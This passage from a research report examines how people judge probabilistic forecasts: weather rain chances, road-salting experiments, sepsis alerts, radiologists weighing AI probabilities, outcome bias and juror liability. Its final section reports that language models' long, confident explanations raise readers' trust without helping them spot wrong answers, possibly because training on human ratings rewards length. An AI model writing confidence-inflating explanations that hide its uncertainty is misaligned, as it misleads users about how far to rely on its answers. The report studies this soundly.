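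Experience with such forecasts helped only a little. The media had reported rain probabilities in Amsterdam since 1975 and did not report them in Athens, but length of exposure did not explain the differences between the European cities. Across individuals, the share of life spent with rain probabilities correlated at 0.2 with choosing the right answer. Some Americans misunderstand these forecasts too. In *20 chance of rain 100 chance of innumeracy*, Begley reports a study of 450 college students by the psychologist Susan Joslyn and her colleagues, and quotes Joslyn's estimate that only about half the population understands such a forecast.

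These misreadings could make a good forecaster look bad. Someone who thinks that a 30 per cent chance of rain means rain for 30 per cent of the day, or over 30 per cent of the area, is certain that some rain will fall and may count a completely dry day as a mistake. Gigerenzer and colleagues did not ask people how much they trusted forecasters, so the effect on reputation is an inference.

The misreadings had little effect on what people said they would do. People who understood the forecast said, on average, that the chance of rain would have to be 56 per cent before they took an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 54 per cent among those who thought the forecast referred to time and 51 per cent among those who thought it referred to area. If these averages are typical, most people would go without an umbrella whether they were told 5.5 or 20 per cent, but rounding 50 per cent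 up to 60 would change what many of them did.

### Trust when a forecast misses

Joslyn and Jared LeClerc tested in experiments whether people trust a forecaster more for giving a probability, and whether the probability protects that trust when the forecast turns out badly. They published these experiments in 2012 and 2015, and LeClerc (2014) describes them in detail in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*.

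In the first, 304 students at the University of Washington each managed an imaginary road maintenance company for 120 winter nights. Every night they saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and chose whether to spend $1,000 on salting the roads. If they did not salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $6,000 penalty. Salting was therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above one in six. After each decision they learned the actual temperature, and they could earn a few real dollars by managing their budget well.

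One group saw only the forecast temperature. A second also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and a third saw it as a number of days out of "100 days like this". A fourth group instead received a recommendation on whether to salt from what the instructions called an advanced computer system. The temperature forecasts missed by an average of 3.3°F on half of the nights and 6.5°F on the other half. The stated chances of freezing matched how often it froze.

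The table shows results for participants who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Losses are nightly averages relative to the best possible decisions and do not depend on luck.

| What participants saw | Trust (1 to 5) | Loss with accurate forecasts | Loss with inaccurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 2.14 | $140 | $521 |
| Temperature and advice | 2.21 | $127 | $459 |
| Temperature and percentage chance | 2.58 | $91 | $355 |
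| Temperature and days out of 100 | 2.82 | $89 | $320 |

Participants who saw either kind of probability trusted the forecasts more than those who saw only a temperature, and they made better decisions. LeClerc suggests that a forecaster who admits uncertainty seems less wrong when the temperature is not as predicted. If that were the whole explanation, probabilities should have helped trust most when the misses were large, but larger misses reduced trust in all the groups, and the drop did not differ significantly between them. The probabilities did limit the harm that larger misses did to decisions. Burgeno (2022), in *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust*, summarises the 2012 article as showing that they limited the harm to trust as well, but LeClerc's analysis does not support that.

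The benefit also depended on seeing the accurate forecasts first. Probabilities made no significant difference to trust or decisions among participants who started with the inaccurate ones. When these participants moved on to sixty nights of accurate forecasts, their trust was still lower, at 2.36 compared with 2.86 among those who had seen the same forecasts first.

A bare percentage may not be enough to increase trust. In a later experiment with 178 students, LeClerc combined the computer's advice with a probability. Participants who saw the probability as days out of 100 trusted the forecasts more than those who saw only a temperature (2.77 against 2.43). Trust among those who saw a percentage (2.47) did not differ significantly from trust in the temperature-only group.

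The main limitation of these experiments, for overseers who judge probabilities, is that they compared a calibrated probability only with no probability. No participant saw a forecaster who said 5 per cent when the chance was 25 per cent, so the results do not show whether an overconfident forecaster would have earned even more trust. The chance of freezing was also almost never above 50 per cent, so someone who counted a forecast as correct whenever the more likely outcome happened would have thought the probabilities right on most nights.

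### False alarms and the cry-wolf effect

A good warning system can look bad for the same reason a good forecast can. When precautions cost little, the system should warn even of unlikely dangers, so most of its warnings will be false alarms. The computer's advice in the road-salting experiment was the best available, but the temperature stayed above freezing on about 60 per cent of the nights when it recommended salting. Participants stopped following the advice after an average of three nights. LeClerc explained the advice to another group of students, either by showing them the arithmetic or by telling them why following it would pay in the long run. Neither explanation significantly increased trust or improved the average value of their decisions.

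People may stop responding to warnings after too many false alarms. One proposed remedy is to warn less often, which LeClerc tested with 388 students in a shorter version of the task. The penalty was $5,000, and salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 20 per cent. The computer recommended salting whenever the chance reached 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the group. Half of those who received advice also saw the chance of freezing. It froze on 18 of the 60 nights.

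| Chance at which the computer advised salting | False alarms | Freezes without a warning | Trust with advice only (1 to 6) | Trust with advice and probability (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 38 | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20 per cent | 29 | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30 per cent | 18 | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40 per cent | 8 | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

The cry-wolf effect was small. When both kinds of advice are combined, trust rose by less than half a point on the six-point scale as false alarms became rarer. The experiment could not test extreme cases, because the share of warnings that were false alarms ranged only from 53 per cent for the least cautious system to 68 per cent for the most cautious. Outside the laboratory, the evidence is mixed. LeClerc cites hurricane research in which some residents gave past false alarms as a reason for staying, but also an analysis suggesting that most people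 who evacuate unnecessarily would evacuate again.

Showing participants the probability of freezing worked better than warning them less often. Among those whose computer used the correct 20 per cent threshold, participants who also saw the probability made better decisions and followed the advice more closely. Their trust was also higher, although that difference was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.09). Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 per cent, which reduced the number of warnings, had no significant effect on decisions, compliance or trust.

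These results also bear on the wet bias. Raising the threshold from 10 to 40 per cent removed 30 false alarms and added 11 freezes without a warning, each of which could cost five times as much as salting. Trust still rose, which suggests that people don't generally resent a missed event far more than a needless warning. But this may not apply to rain, because a participant who followed a false alarm lost $1,000, whereas someone who carries an umbrella on a dry day loses almost nothing.

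### Forecasts that change before the storm

Forecasters also worry that people will stop trusting them if they change their minds. Burgeno describes a case from October 2016, when forecasters warned western Washington of extraordinary winds. New model results then showed that such winds had become much less likely, but the forecasters kept the warning in place to avoid seeming inconsistent. The extreme winds never came, and the forecast drew criticism across the country.

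Burgeno and Joslyn ran four experiments to test whether inconsistent forecasts reduce trust. Participants were told to advise schools to close on a Wednesday if they expected at least six inches of snow. They saw Monday's forecast and then Tuesday's, made a decision, learned how much snow had fallen and rated their trust in the forecasts. The first three experiments used invented forecasts in which the change between Monday and Tuesday was usually about as large as Tuesday's error. Inaccuracy reduced trust more than inconsistency did. Keeping an outdated forecast to protect trust is therefore likely to backfire if the newer one is more accurate.

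The fourth experiment used forecasts based on historical records, and half of the participants also saw the probability of six or more inches. *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust* reports that inaccurate forecasts lowered trust, but less so when participants had a probability. LeClerc's analysis did not find this protective effect on trust. Participants with a probability also made better decisions. Unexpectedly, participants trusted forecasts that changed between Monday and Tuesday more than those that did not, especially when the forecasts included probabilities. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that the change may have alerted people to the uncertainty and made them more cautious.

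The experiments give fairly good evidence that a reliable probability raises trust in a forecast, and weaker evidence that it reduces the effect of a miss. *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, a systematic review by Ripberger and colleagues, covers a wider range of research on how people respond to risk messages that contain probabilities. It concludes that average people can understand and use probabilities if they are presented suitably, and that probabilities then generally improve decisions. *Decisions With Uncertainty*, an article on the same kind of research, finds that numerical estimates increase trust but that this advantage depends critically on how forecasters express them. This is consistent with LeClerc's results, which were stronger for days out of 100 than for percentages.

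Using a probability well is a different skill from checking whether it is accurate. A person who salts the road when the forecast chance of ice is 25 per cent, but not when it is 10 per cent, is using the forecast sensibly, but would do the same if the true chances were 40 and 15 per cent.

### Why weather is a favourable case

Untrained people can check weather forecasts more easily than forecasts on almost any other subject. Scientific American's *The $31-billion question* reports a November 2006 survey of 1,520 Americans in which nearly nine in ten said they checked forecasts regularly. They see the outcome for themselves within days, and the scale is familiar. In LeClerc's first experiment, many of those who saw only a temperature said they salted when the forecast was 34°F, two degrees above freezing, so they had evidently learned that such forecasts can be wrong.

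Public trust does seem to reflect one real difference in quality, which is that forecasts are less accurate further ahead. Most people in the survey trusted forecasts for less than three days ahead. In Bickel and Kim's data, The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts had a Brier score 36 per cent better than a constant forecast of the average frequency of rain. The advantage was 16 per cent at three days and had almost disappeared by seven. People may have learned this from experience, or they may assume that the distant future is harder to predict.

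Noticing poor calibration takes more effort, but it is possible for the most common forecasts. The Weather Channel gave a 20 per cent chance of rain in 28 per cent of its same-day forecasts. A viewer could test whether "20 per cent" means 20 per cent or 5.5 per cent by recording whether it rained on each of those days. If the true figure is 5.5 per cent and the days are unrelated, the viewer would need about 35 such days on average, or roughly four months of forecasts, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of 5.5 per cent. The World's *Bad weather* (2013) describes how Stefanie Eggleston, a fifth-grade pupil in Missouri, and her father kept a longer record, noting the forecasts on every local television network each night for seven months, and concluded that forecasters were less accurate than people might think.

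Errors in rarely issued forecasts are harder to notice. It takes about 57 forecasts on average to tell whether rain follows a "70 per cent" forecast 84 per cent of the time or 70 per cent of the time. In Bickel and Kim's data, the channel gave a 70 per cent chance for the same day only about five times a year in any one place. A viewer would therefore need more than eleven years of forecasts, so an ordinary viewer is unlikely to discover the error even though forecasts are issued daily.

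Even with a careful record, the choice of the best forecaster also depends on how accuracy is measured. Brooks and colleagues compared predictions of the highest temperature four days ahead. One Oklahoma City forecaster was most often within the correct five-degree band, on 28 per cent of days, but also made serious errors most often, on 16 per cent. Another was correct least often, on 25 per cent of days, but made serious errors on only 12 per cent and had the smallest average error. Each could truthfully claim to be the more accurate. People who value exact hits, as most of Dietvorst's participants did, would choose the first, while people who fear large misses would choose the second.

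## Medical risk scores judged by clinicians and jurors

Medical predictions are harder to check than rain forecasts because the predicted events are often rare and successful treatment can prevent them. If a warning of infection leads a doctor to give antibiotics in time, the patient stays well and the warning looks like a false alarm. The doctors and nurses who receive these warnings are experts in medicine, but many have little training in probability. Jurors may judge the same systems with no training in either, and only after a patient has come to harm.

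### How a 10 per cent risk becomes an alert

A clinical risk model uses a patient's records to estimate the chance of an event such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital chooses a threshold, and the software displays an alert when the estimate reaches it, so staff don't usually watch the estimate itself.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 10 per cent risk of an event, and about 100 of them go on to have it. If the alert threshold is 10 per cent, all 1,000 patients trigger an alert, and about nine alerts in ten look wrong even though the model is perfectly calibrated. For a doctor who receives ten of these alerts, there is a 35 per cent chance that none of the ten patients has the event.

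A clinician who judges this model by counting hits can reach opposite conclusions, depending on what the model displays. If the clinician sees "10 per cent", the model will seem right 900 times, because it gave the event a low probability and the event didn't happen. If the clinician sees only an alert and takes it as a prediction of the event, the model will seem wrong 900 times.

Neither count shows whether the alerts are worthwhile, which depends on how the burden of responding compares with the harm it prevents. Clinicians also can't detect overconfidence from a record of alerts, because a model that exaggerated the same patients' risk to 20 per cent would trigger the same 1,000 alerts, with the same 100 hits. Clinicians who saw the risk estimates could eventually tell the two models apart, but they would need about 82 patients on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right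 one.

Real alert systems have similar records. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) examined the second version of a sepsis model that the software company Epic builds into its medical records. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The study covered 31,951 hospital visits in the Boston area in 2024, when the model ran silently, so its scores could not affect treatment. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommended for initial evaluation, 14.5 per cent of flagged visits involved sepsis, so there were about six false alerts for every true one. But sepsis occurred in only 3.3 per cent of all visits, so a flagged patient was more than four times as likely as the average patient to develop it.

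These figures don't show whether the model is well calibrated, because its score is not a probability. A score of 25 does not mean a 25 per cent chance of sepsis.

Clinicians would see a worse record than 14.5 per cent, because the score can trigger repeated alerts for the same patient. When Tuttle and colleagues checked each hourly prediction against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, only about 4 per cent of the positive predictions were right. Many hospitals let staff mute alerts for a while, but simulated muting made the model less useful. The chance that it would rank a patient who was about to develop sepsis above one who was not fell from 62 to 53 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from random ranking. This was probably because muting after early false alarms blocked later correct alerts.

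Researchers also judge alerts by the share that are correct. *Machine Learning Model for Sepsis Prediction in Prolonged and Chronic Critical Illness* calls its own results "worthless" because at most 21 per cent of the model's alerts would be correct. Such alerts could still be useful if responding to them is a small burden compared with the harm of missing sepsis. *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, a review, advises clinicians to expect false positives as an inherent part of early warning and to treat thresholds as trade-offs that depend on the setting.

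Some alerts are poor. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers checked 382 alerts about medication orders against patients' records and found only 28, or 7.3 per cent, clinically relevant. The sample came from drugs whose alerts doctors often dismissed, so the rate for all alerts may be higher. The 7.3 per cent is close to the hit rate of the perfectly calibrated model, but the model's 900 false alarms concerned patients who faced a real risk when the alert appeared, whereas most of the medication alerts were irrelevant from the start.

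### What an override means

Most evidence on how often clinicians override alerts comes from drug warnings, which seldom state a probability. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of alerts about drugs that may interact. Clinicians overrode 79.8 per cent of the alerts overall, and between 55.4 and 95.7 per cent in individual studies. The share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2 per cent to over 90 per cent, so a high override rate can reflect poor alerts or poor decisions by clinicians. The most common reasons clinicians gave, such as "Will monitor", were little help in determining whether they were tired of alerts.

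Some overrides are sensible responses to a warning. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 59.6 per cent of them. Their most common reason was that they would measure the blood pressure again, which the software records as an override even though the clinician has taken the warning seriously. The next most common reasons were reviewing the patient's chart and discussing the matter with the patient. In written comments, some clinicians disagreed with the recommendation, while others said that the patient could not tolerate the drug or that another doctor was responsible.

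Repeated false alarms may still do harm. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians can get into the habit of overriding alerts and miss the ones that matter. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* reports that many trainees find existing sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful. These alerts tend to be tuned more to catch cases than to avoid false alarms, which may be the right choice because sepsis kills quickly.

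Experience with a system can also make clinicians accept its findings more often. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, radiologists agreed with 84 per cent of the AI's positive findings and 97 per cent of its negative ones. They rejected 30 per cent of the positive findings at first, but only 12 per cent by the second year.

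The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or just become more willing to defer to it. Each radiologist's monthly workload nearly doubled over the period, which could have encouraged deference. Patient mortality did not change. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them.

### How clinicians estimate risk

Clinicians need some idea of how common a disease is to recognise a good probability estimate. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in American primary care, about half of them doctors still in training. Respondents estimated the chance of a disease in each of four patients before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The researchers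 compared these estimates with ranges that an expert panel had drawn from published research.

| Suspected disease | Before the test: median estimate | Before the test: evidence | After a positive test: median estimate | After a positive test: evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80 per cent | 25–42 per cent | 95 per cent | 46–65 per cent |
| Breast cancer | 5 per cent | 0.2–0.3 per cent | 50 per cent | 3–9 per cent |
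| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 10 per cent | 1–4.4 per cent | 70 per cent | 2–11 per cent |
| Urinary tract infection | 20 per cent | 0–1 per cent | 80 per cent | 0–8.3 per cent |

Practitioners overestimated the chance of disease in every case, including after negative results. Most of the error came from overestimating that chance before the test. For example, they adjusted about correctly for a urine test but had started with far too high a chance of infection. They also misjudged some tests. They treated a positive exercise test for heart disease as about 21 times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it, when the true figure is between 2 and 2.7. After a negative mammogram, the typical practitioner did not lower the estimated chance of breast cancer.

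Practitioners also struggled when the question supplied all the numbers. They were asked about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. Of 1,000 people tested, about 51 will test positive and only one of them will be ill, so a positive result means about a 2 per cent chance of disease. The practitioners' median answer was 95 per cent. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 family doctors in Istanbul also gave estimates that were too high in all six scenarios.

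These errors could affect treatment. In Morgan and colleagues' study, 78 per cent of respondents would have treated the patient for heart disease after a positive exercise test, although the chance of disease was at most 11 per cent. One participant said that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine".

The survey suggests that a well-calibrated model could seem too cautious. The typical practitioner would put a woman's chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram at 50 per cent, and might think a model that estimated 6 per cent had missed something. A model that exaggerated the risk would seem more sensible. However, this is an inference, because the respondents saw no AI estimates and had no reference material to consult.

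### Radiologists with an AI's probabilities

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how radiologists respond to an AI's probabilities. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients in Stanford University's health system. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone, some with the AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. They gave a probability for each possible abnormality and recommended whether to treat or follow up. In two of the experiment's three designs, the same radiologist read the same case with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how the AI's probabilities changed that radiologist's estimates.

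The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and used only the image. Before starting, the radiologists read about its performance and saw its output for fifty example patients. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

By this standard the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18 per cent, but did not make the radiologists significantly more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history brought their estimates 4 per cent closer to the correct answer.

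Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and less accurate when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but made those who had been confident that nothing was wrong less accurate.

Extra information should not make someone less accurate on average if they use it correctly, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for mistakes in how radiologists combined the two estimates. They used the model

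log odds of the final estimate = *b* × AI evidence + *d* × log odds of the radiologist's own estimate.

The AI evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely the AI's output is when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. The weight on this evidence is *b*, and the weight on the radiologist's own evidence is *d*. Both equal 1 for someone who combines the evidence perfectly, provided the AI evidence includes only what the radiologist did not already know. In the best-fitting version, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence less than a third of the weight they gave their own.

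Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of an abnormality, and the AI then gives an output that is nine times as likely when the abnormality is present as when it is absent. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the chance should rise to 69 per cent. A radiologist with the estimated weights would raise it only to 34 per cent.

The AI's advice sometimes did harm because radiologists treated its estimate as independent of their own, even though both were based on the same X-ray. Their other mistake, giving the AI too little weight, would only have reduced the benefit of its advice. Suppose 15 per cent of patients have an abnormality, and a radiologist who notices a shadow puts the chance at 40 per cent. The AI estimates 30 per cent. Taken alone, that number suggests disease because it is twice the usual rate. But the radiologist has already allowed for the shadow,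 so the AI's lower number may be a reason to reduce the estimate. A radiologist with the estimated weights would raise it to 47 per cent. The real radiologists made this kind of error. When the AI's probability was between 20 and 60 per cent, they raised their estimates on average, although correct updating would have lowered them.

A lack of effort or trust does not seem to explain the results. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference, and only 16 per cent of participants later described the AI as inaccurate. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which studies how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found that people gave AI advice too little weight. Zonca and colleagues' participants also gave too little weight to an artificial adviser in a task involving moving dots.

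A calibrated AI has to give middling probabilities when an X-ray is unclear, and those were the probabilities that made radiologists less accurate. A hospital that judged the AI by how well its radiologists performed with it would therefore penalize it for reporting uncertainty accurately. A developer might respond by overstating the AI's evidence to make up for the low weight radiologists give it. This could improve some decisions, but it would worsen others, and radiologists might learn to discount the numbers further. Agarwal and colleagues instead recommend having either the radiologist or the AI decide most cases alone.

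The experiment varied whether radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, but not how well calibrated those probabilities were. Neither this experiment nor the study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues compared a calibrated system with an overconfident one over repeated outcomes, so neither shows which system clinicians would come to prefer.

### Judging a decision by whether the patient survived

Outcome bias is easiest to measure when the judge knows everything the decision-maker knew. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the case, and the man dies in another.

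Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated this and other medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating of the physician's decision was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. The same students rated both versions, and many said they remembered their earlier answers and repeated them, which probably made the difference smaller. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias.

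In a later experiment, participants judged gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel, so the decision-maker could not have had private information. A man could take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be useful evidence when a judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. For example, a patient's death may be evidence that the physician overlooked a danger. But participants in these experiments already had all the relevant information, so they could learn nothing more about the quality of the decision from the outcome.

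Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The average rating of the physician's decision was 1.81 after a successful operation and 0.45 after a failed one. Both averages were positive, meaning that people on average thought the decision was right, but they were much less sure after a failure.

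Most of these participants, unlike the students, thought outcomes should count. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), their average answer was about 4.3. Only 44 people said outcomes should not count, and even they rated the decision higher after a success (1.71 against 0.96). Telling overseers to ignore the outcome may therefore fail, because many people disagree with the principle and those who accept it do not fully follow it.

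Participants in both studies judged decisions, not forecasts. Someone who blames the physician for the death can still believe the risk was 8 per cent. But a system that gives a probability may still be blamed for a bad outcome, because Collins and Mandel's participants seemed to treat a probability as a recommendation and judge the adviser by the outcome.

### When the AI saw what the radiologist missed

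Courts judge a medical decision after a bad outcome has already happened. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) cites a malpractice case in which a radiologist had missed a cancer. Expert witnesses for the defence argued that the cancer was visible only to someone who already knew where to look. The plaintiff won more than $800,000.

An AI's finding can make a missed abnormality seem even more obvious. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about two radiologists, one sued for missing a brain bleed and the other for missing an abnormality in the chest. Some read a version with no AI. In the others, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants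 also learned how often the AI made mistakes.

In the brain bleed case, the radiologist missed the bleed in every version. Just over 56 per cent of jurors sided with the patient when there was no AI, half when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters when the AI had found it.

Disclosing the AI's error rates made participants more favourable to the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants its false omission rate (the share of its negative results that are wrong) reduced the proportion who sided with the patient from half to a third.

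Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as "magic", and become more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it once they know that it makes errors. That could explain a drop in liability when the radiologist and the AI disagree, but in this comparison they agreed. A low false omission rate would offer another explanation, because if the AI rarely misses a bleed, missing this one suggests that it was hard to see. A high rate would make the AI's agreement a weaker defence. The drop in liability therefore shows that error rates influence jurors, but not necessarily that jurors interpret them correctly.

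Jurors' verdicts may also depend on how the radiologist worked with the AI. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that in a follow-up experiment, nearly 300 mock jurors reacted differently to a missed brain bleed depending on how the radiologist had used the AI. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes Bernstein as saying that perceptions of AI and human liability are changing quickly.

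Jurors and clinicians see very different samples of an AI's record. If a doctor dismisses all 1,000 alerts in the 10 per cent example, the doctor will see 900 patients who didn't need the warning. Only the other 100 cases could lead to a lawsuit over a missed event, and the AI was right in all of them. Clinicians can therefore see a calibrated system as unreliable while jurors see it as infallible. Jurors would need to know what share of the AI's alerts are false to correct their impression.

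A hospital deciding whether to keep an AI may see an equally unrepresentative sample of its results. Lehner and Yeo illustrate this with invented figures for cancer screening. Among 1,000 patients, using the AI leads clinicians to find 25 cancers they would otherwise have missed and to miss 10 they would otherwise have found. A missed cancer usually prompts a review, so the hospital learns of 8 of the 10 misses. Nobody investigates a correct diagnosis, so it learns, on average, of only 0.25 of the 25 successes. In their model, the AI more than doubles the benefit from better diagnoses, but blame for the misses leaves the people who chose it slightly worse off than if they had never used it.

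## AI advisers whose confidence and results users can see

A hospital learns of some of an AI's mistakes and few of its successes, but experimenters can show people the result of every piece of advice. They can also set how confident the AI sounds and how often it is right. Few experiments both show people the results and vary the AI's stated confidence. Some show the results of an AI that states no probability, while others vary the stated confidence but hide the results.

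### Trust after a visible mistake

People have often been slow to use algorithms that predict better than they do. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) cite Grove and Meehl's review of 136 studies that compared algorithms with clinicians. The algorithms did better in 64 studies, about equally well in 64 and worse in eight, yet health workers seldom used them. This reluctance is called algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people tend to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make errors. This effect is separate from diminishing sensitivity to error.

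A well-calibrated AI would soon lose people's trust if they abandoned every AI they saw err. Ahn and colleagues' experiments are a more direct test of this than most, because their AI stated probabilities. In two online experiments, 1,511 people read about 12 couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. Participants then saw the AI's estimate, also from 0 to 100 per cent, and could revise their own. Some learned the outcome after each couple, and some saw charts explaining the AI's estimates. The bonus for each estimate decreased with its squared error, the measure used in the Brier score.

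In both experiments, participants who saw the outcomes moved about 0.3 standard deviations further towards the AI's estimates than those who did not. The explanations had no reliable effect. So seeing an AI's mistakes need not stop people relying on it if they also see that it is usually right. This AI picked the correct outcome about 79 per cent of the time in tests, and was more accurate on average than the participants' first estimates.

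However, when participants followed the AI on one couple and their own first estimate turned out to be closer, they relied on the AI less for the next couple. Participants who never saw outcomes showed no such drop.

Even a calibrated AI will sometimes move a participant's estimate further from the outcome. Suppose a participant puts the chance that a couple will want a second date at 50 per cent, then moves to 70 after the AI says 70. If the AI is right about the chance, the couple will not want a second date three times in ten, and in those cases the participant would have been closer by staying at 50. A participant who then discounts the AI's next estimate is reacting to bad luck rather than to a flaw in the forecast.

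Seeing outcomes also made participants' revisions more erratic. The share that went past the AI's estimate rose from 8 to 21 per cent, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3 to 7 per cent. This may be why seeing outcomes improved accuracy only slightly, and significantly in just one of the experiments. Ahn and colleagues' main measure of error was the absolute difference between estimate and outcome. This is a form of the improper linear score, which rewards exaggeration, so it could make going past the AI's estimate look better than it was. On this measure, errors kept shrinking until participants had moved about twice the distance from their first estimate to the AI's.

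The AI's probabilities may not have been calibrated either. Ahn and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of couples who did and did not want a second date, although only 18 per cent of couples in the full data wanted one. Unless they corrected for this, an estimate of 50 per cent would correspond to a chance of about 18 per cent among all couples.

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured people's trust in an aid that stated no probability. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and then took a memory test of 40 questions, each asking which of two pictures they had seen. After a participant chose, the aid recommended the left or the right picture. The participant then gave a final answer, learned whether it was correct, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group.

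On average, trust rose by 1.2 to 1.9 points after correct advice and fell by 3.7 to 5.0 points after wrong advice, depending on whether the participant's own answers were right. If those averages held at every level of trust, an aid would have to be right between 66 and 81 per cent of the time to keep users' trust from falling. An aid that was right 70 per cent of the time might lose trust the longer people used it.

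Reacting more strongly to failures than to successes may be reasonable. If someone is trying to tell whether an aid is right 90 or 70 per cent of the time, a failure is three times as likely from the worse aid, while a success is only 1.3 times as likely from the better one, so one failure outweighs four successes. Participants reacted about three times as strongly to failures, which is less than this calculation would justify. They also ranked the aids correctly. After 40 questions, average trust was 57 for the aid that was right 70 per cent of the time, 74 for the 80 per cent aid and 82 for the 90 per cent aid.

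Yang and colleagues found some outcome bias. When participants had first chosen the right picture and the aid recommended the wrong one, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched and ended up wrong, but by 3.7 if they kept their answer. The aid had made the same mistake in both cases. People who switched may have trusted the aid more beforehand, so their trust had further to fall, which could explain part of the difference.

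People also think less of human experts who make visible errors, even harmless ones. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 166 people watch a simulated ultrasound scan for a blood clot while imagining themselves as the patient, and combined their ratings with those of 157 people from an earlier study of academic advising. Participants rated an expert lower after an error, even when an AI caught it and the work ended well. Their trust in the AI depended much less on the expert's performance. The AI never made a mistake, so the study does not show how people would have judged it if it had.

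### Confident wording

Most people who ask a language model a question see an answer and an explanation, but no probability, and at first they can't see whether the answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared what readers inferred from such explanations with the models' internal confidence (the probability a model assigned to its chosen answer or to that answer being true). The study covered 301 people and three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Each participant read the models' answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

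Readers generally thought the answers were more accurate than they were. The choice of questions may explain some of this overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions spread fairly evenly across levels of model confidence, and the models answered only 50 to 63 per cent of them correctly. Readers used to easier questions could reasonably have expected higher accuracy.

That objection does not apply to the other main finding, that readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the correct one 75 to 78 per cent of the time. Readers' confidence was higher for the correct one only 59 or 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models' explanations conveyed little of the information they had about which answers were doubtful.

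Longer explanations made readers more confident without making them better at spotting errors. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have taught models to write long explanations, since people tend to prefer longer, more detailed answers.

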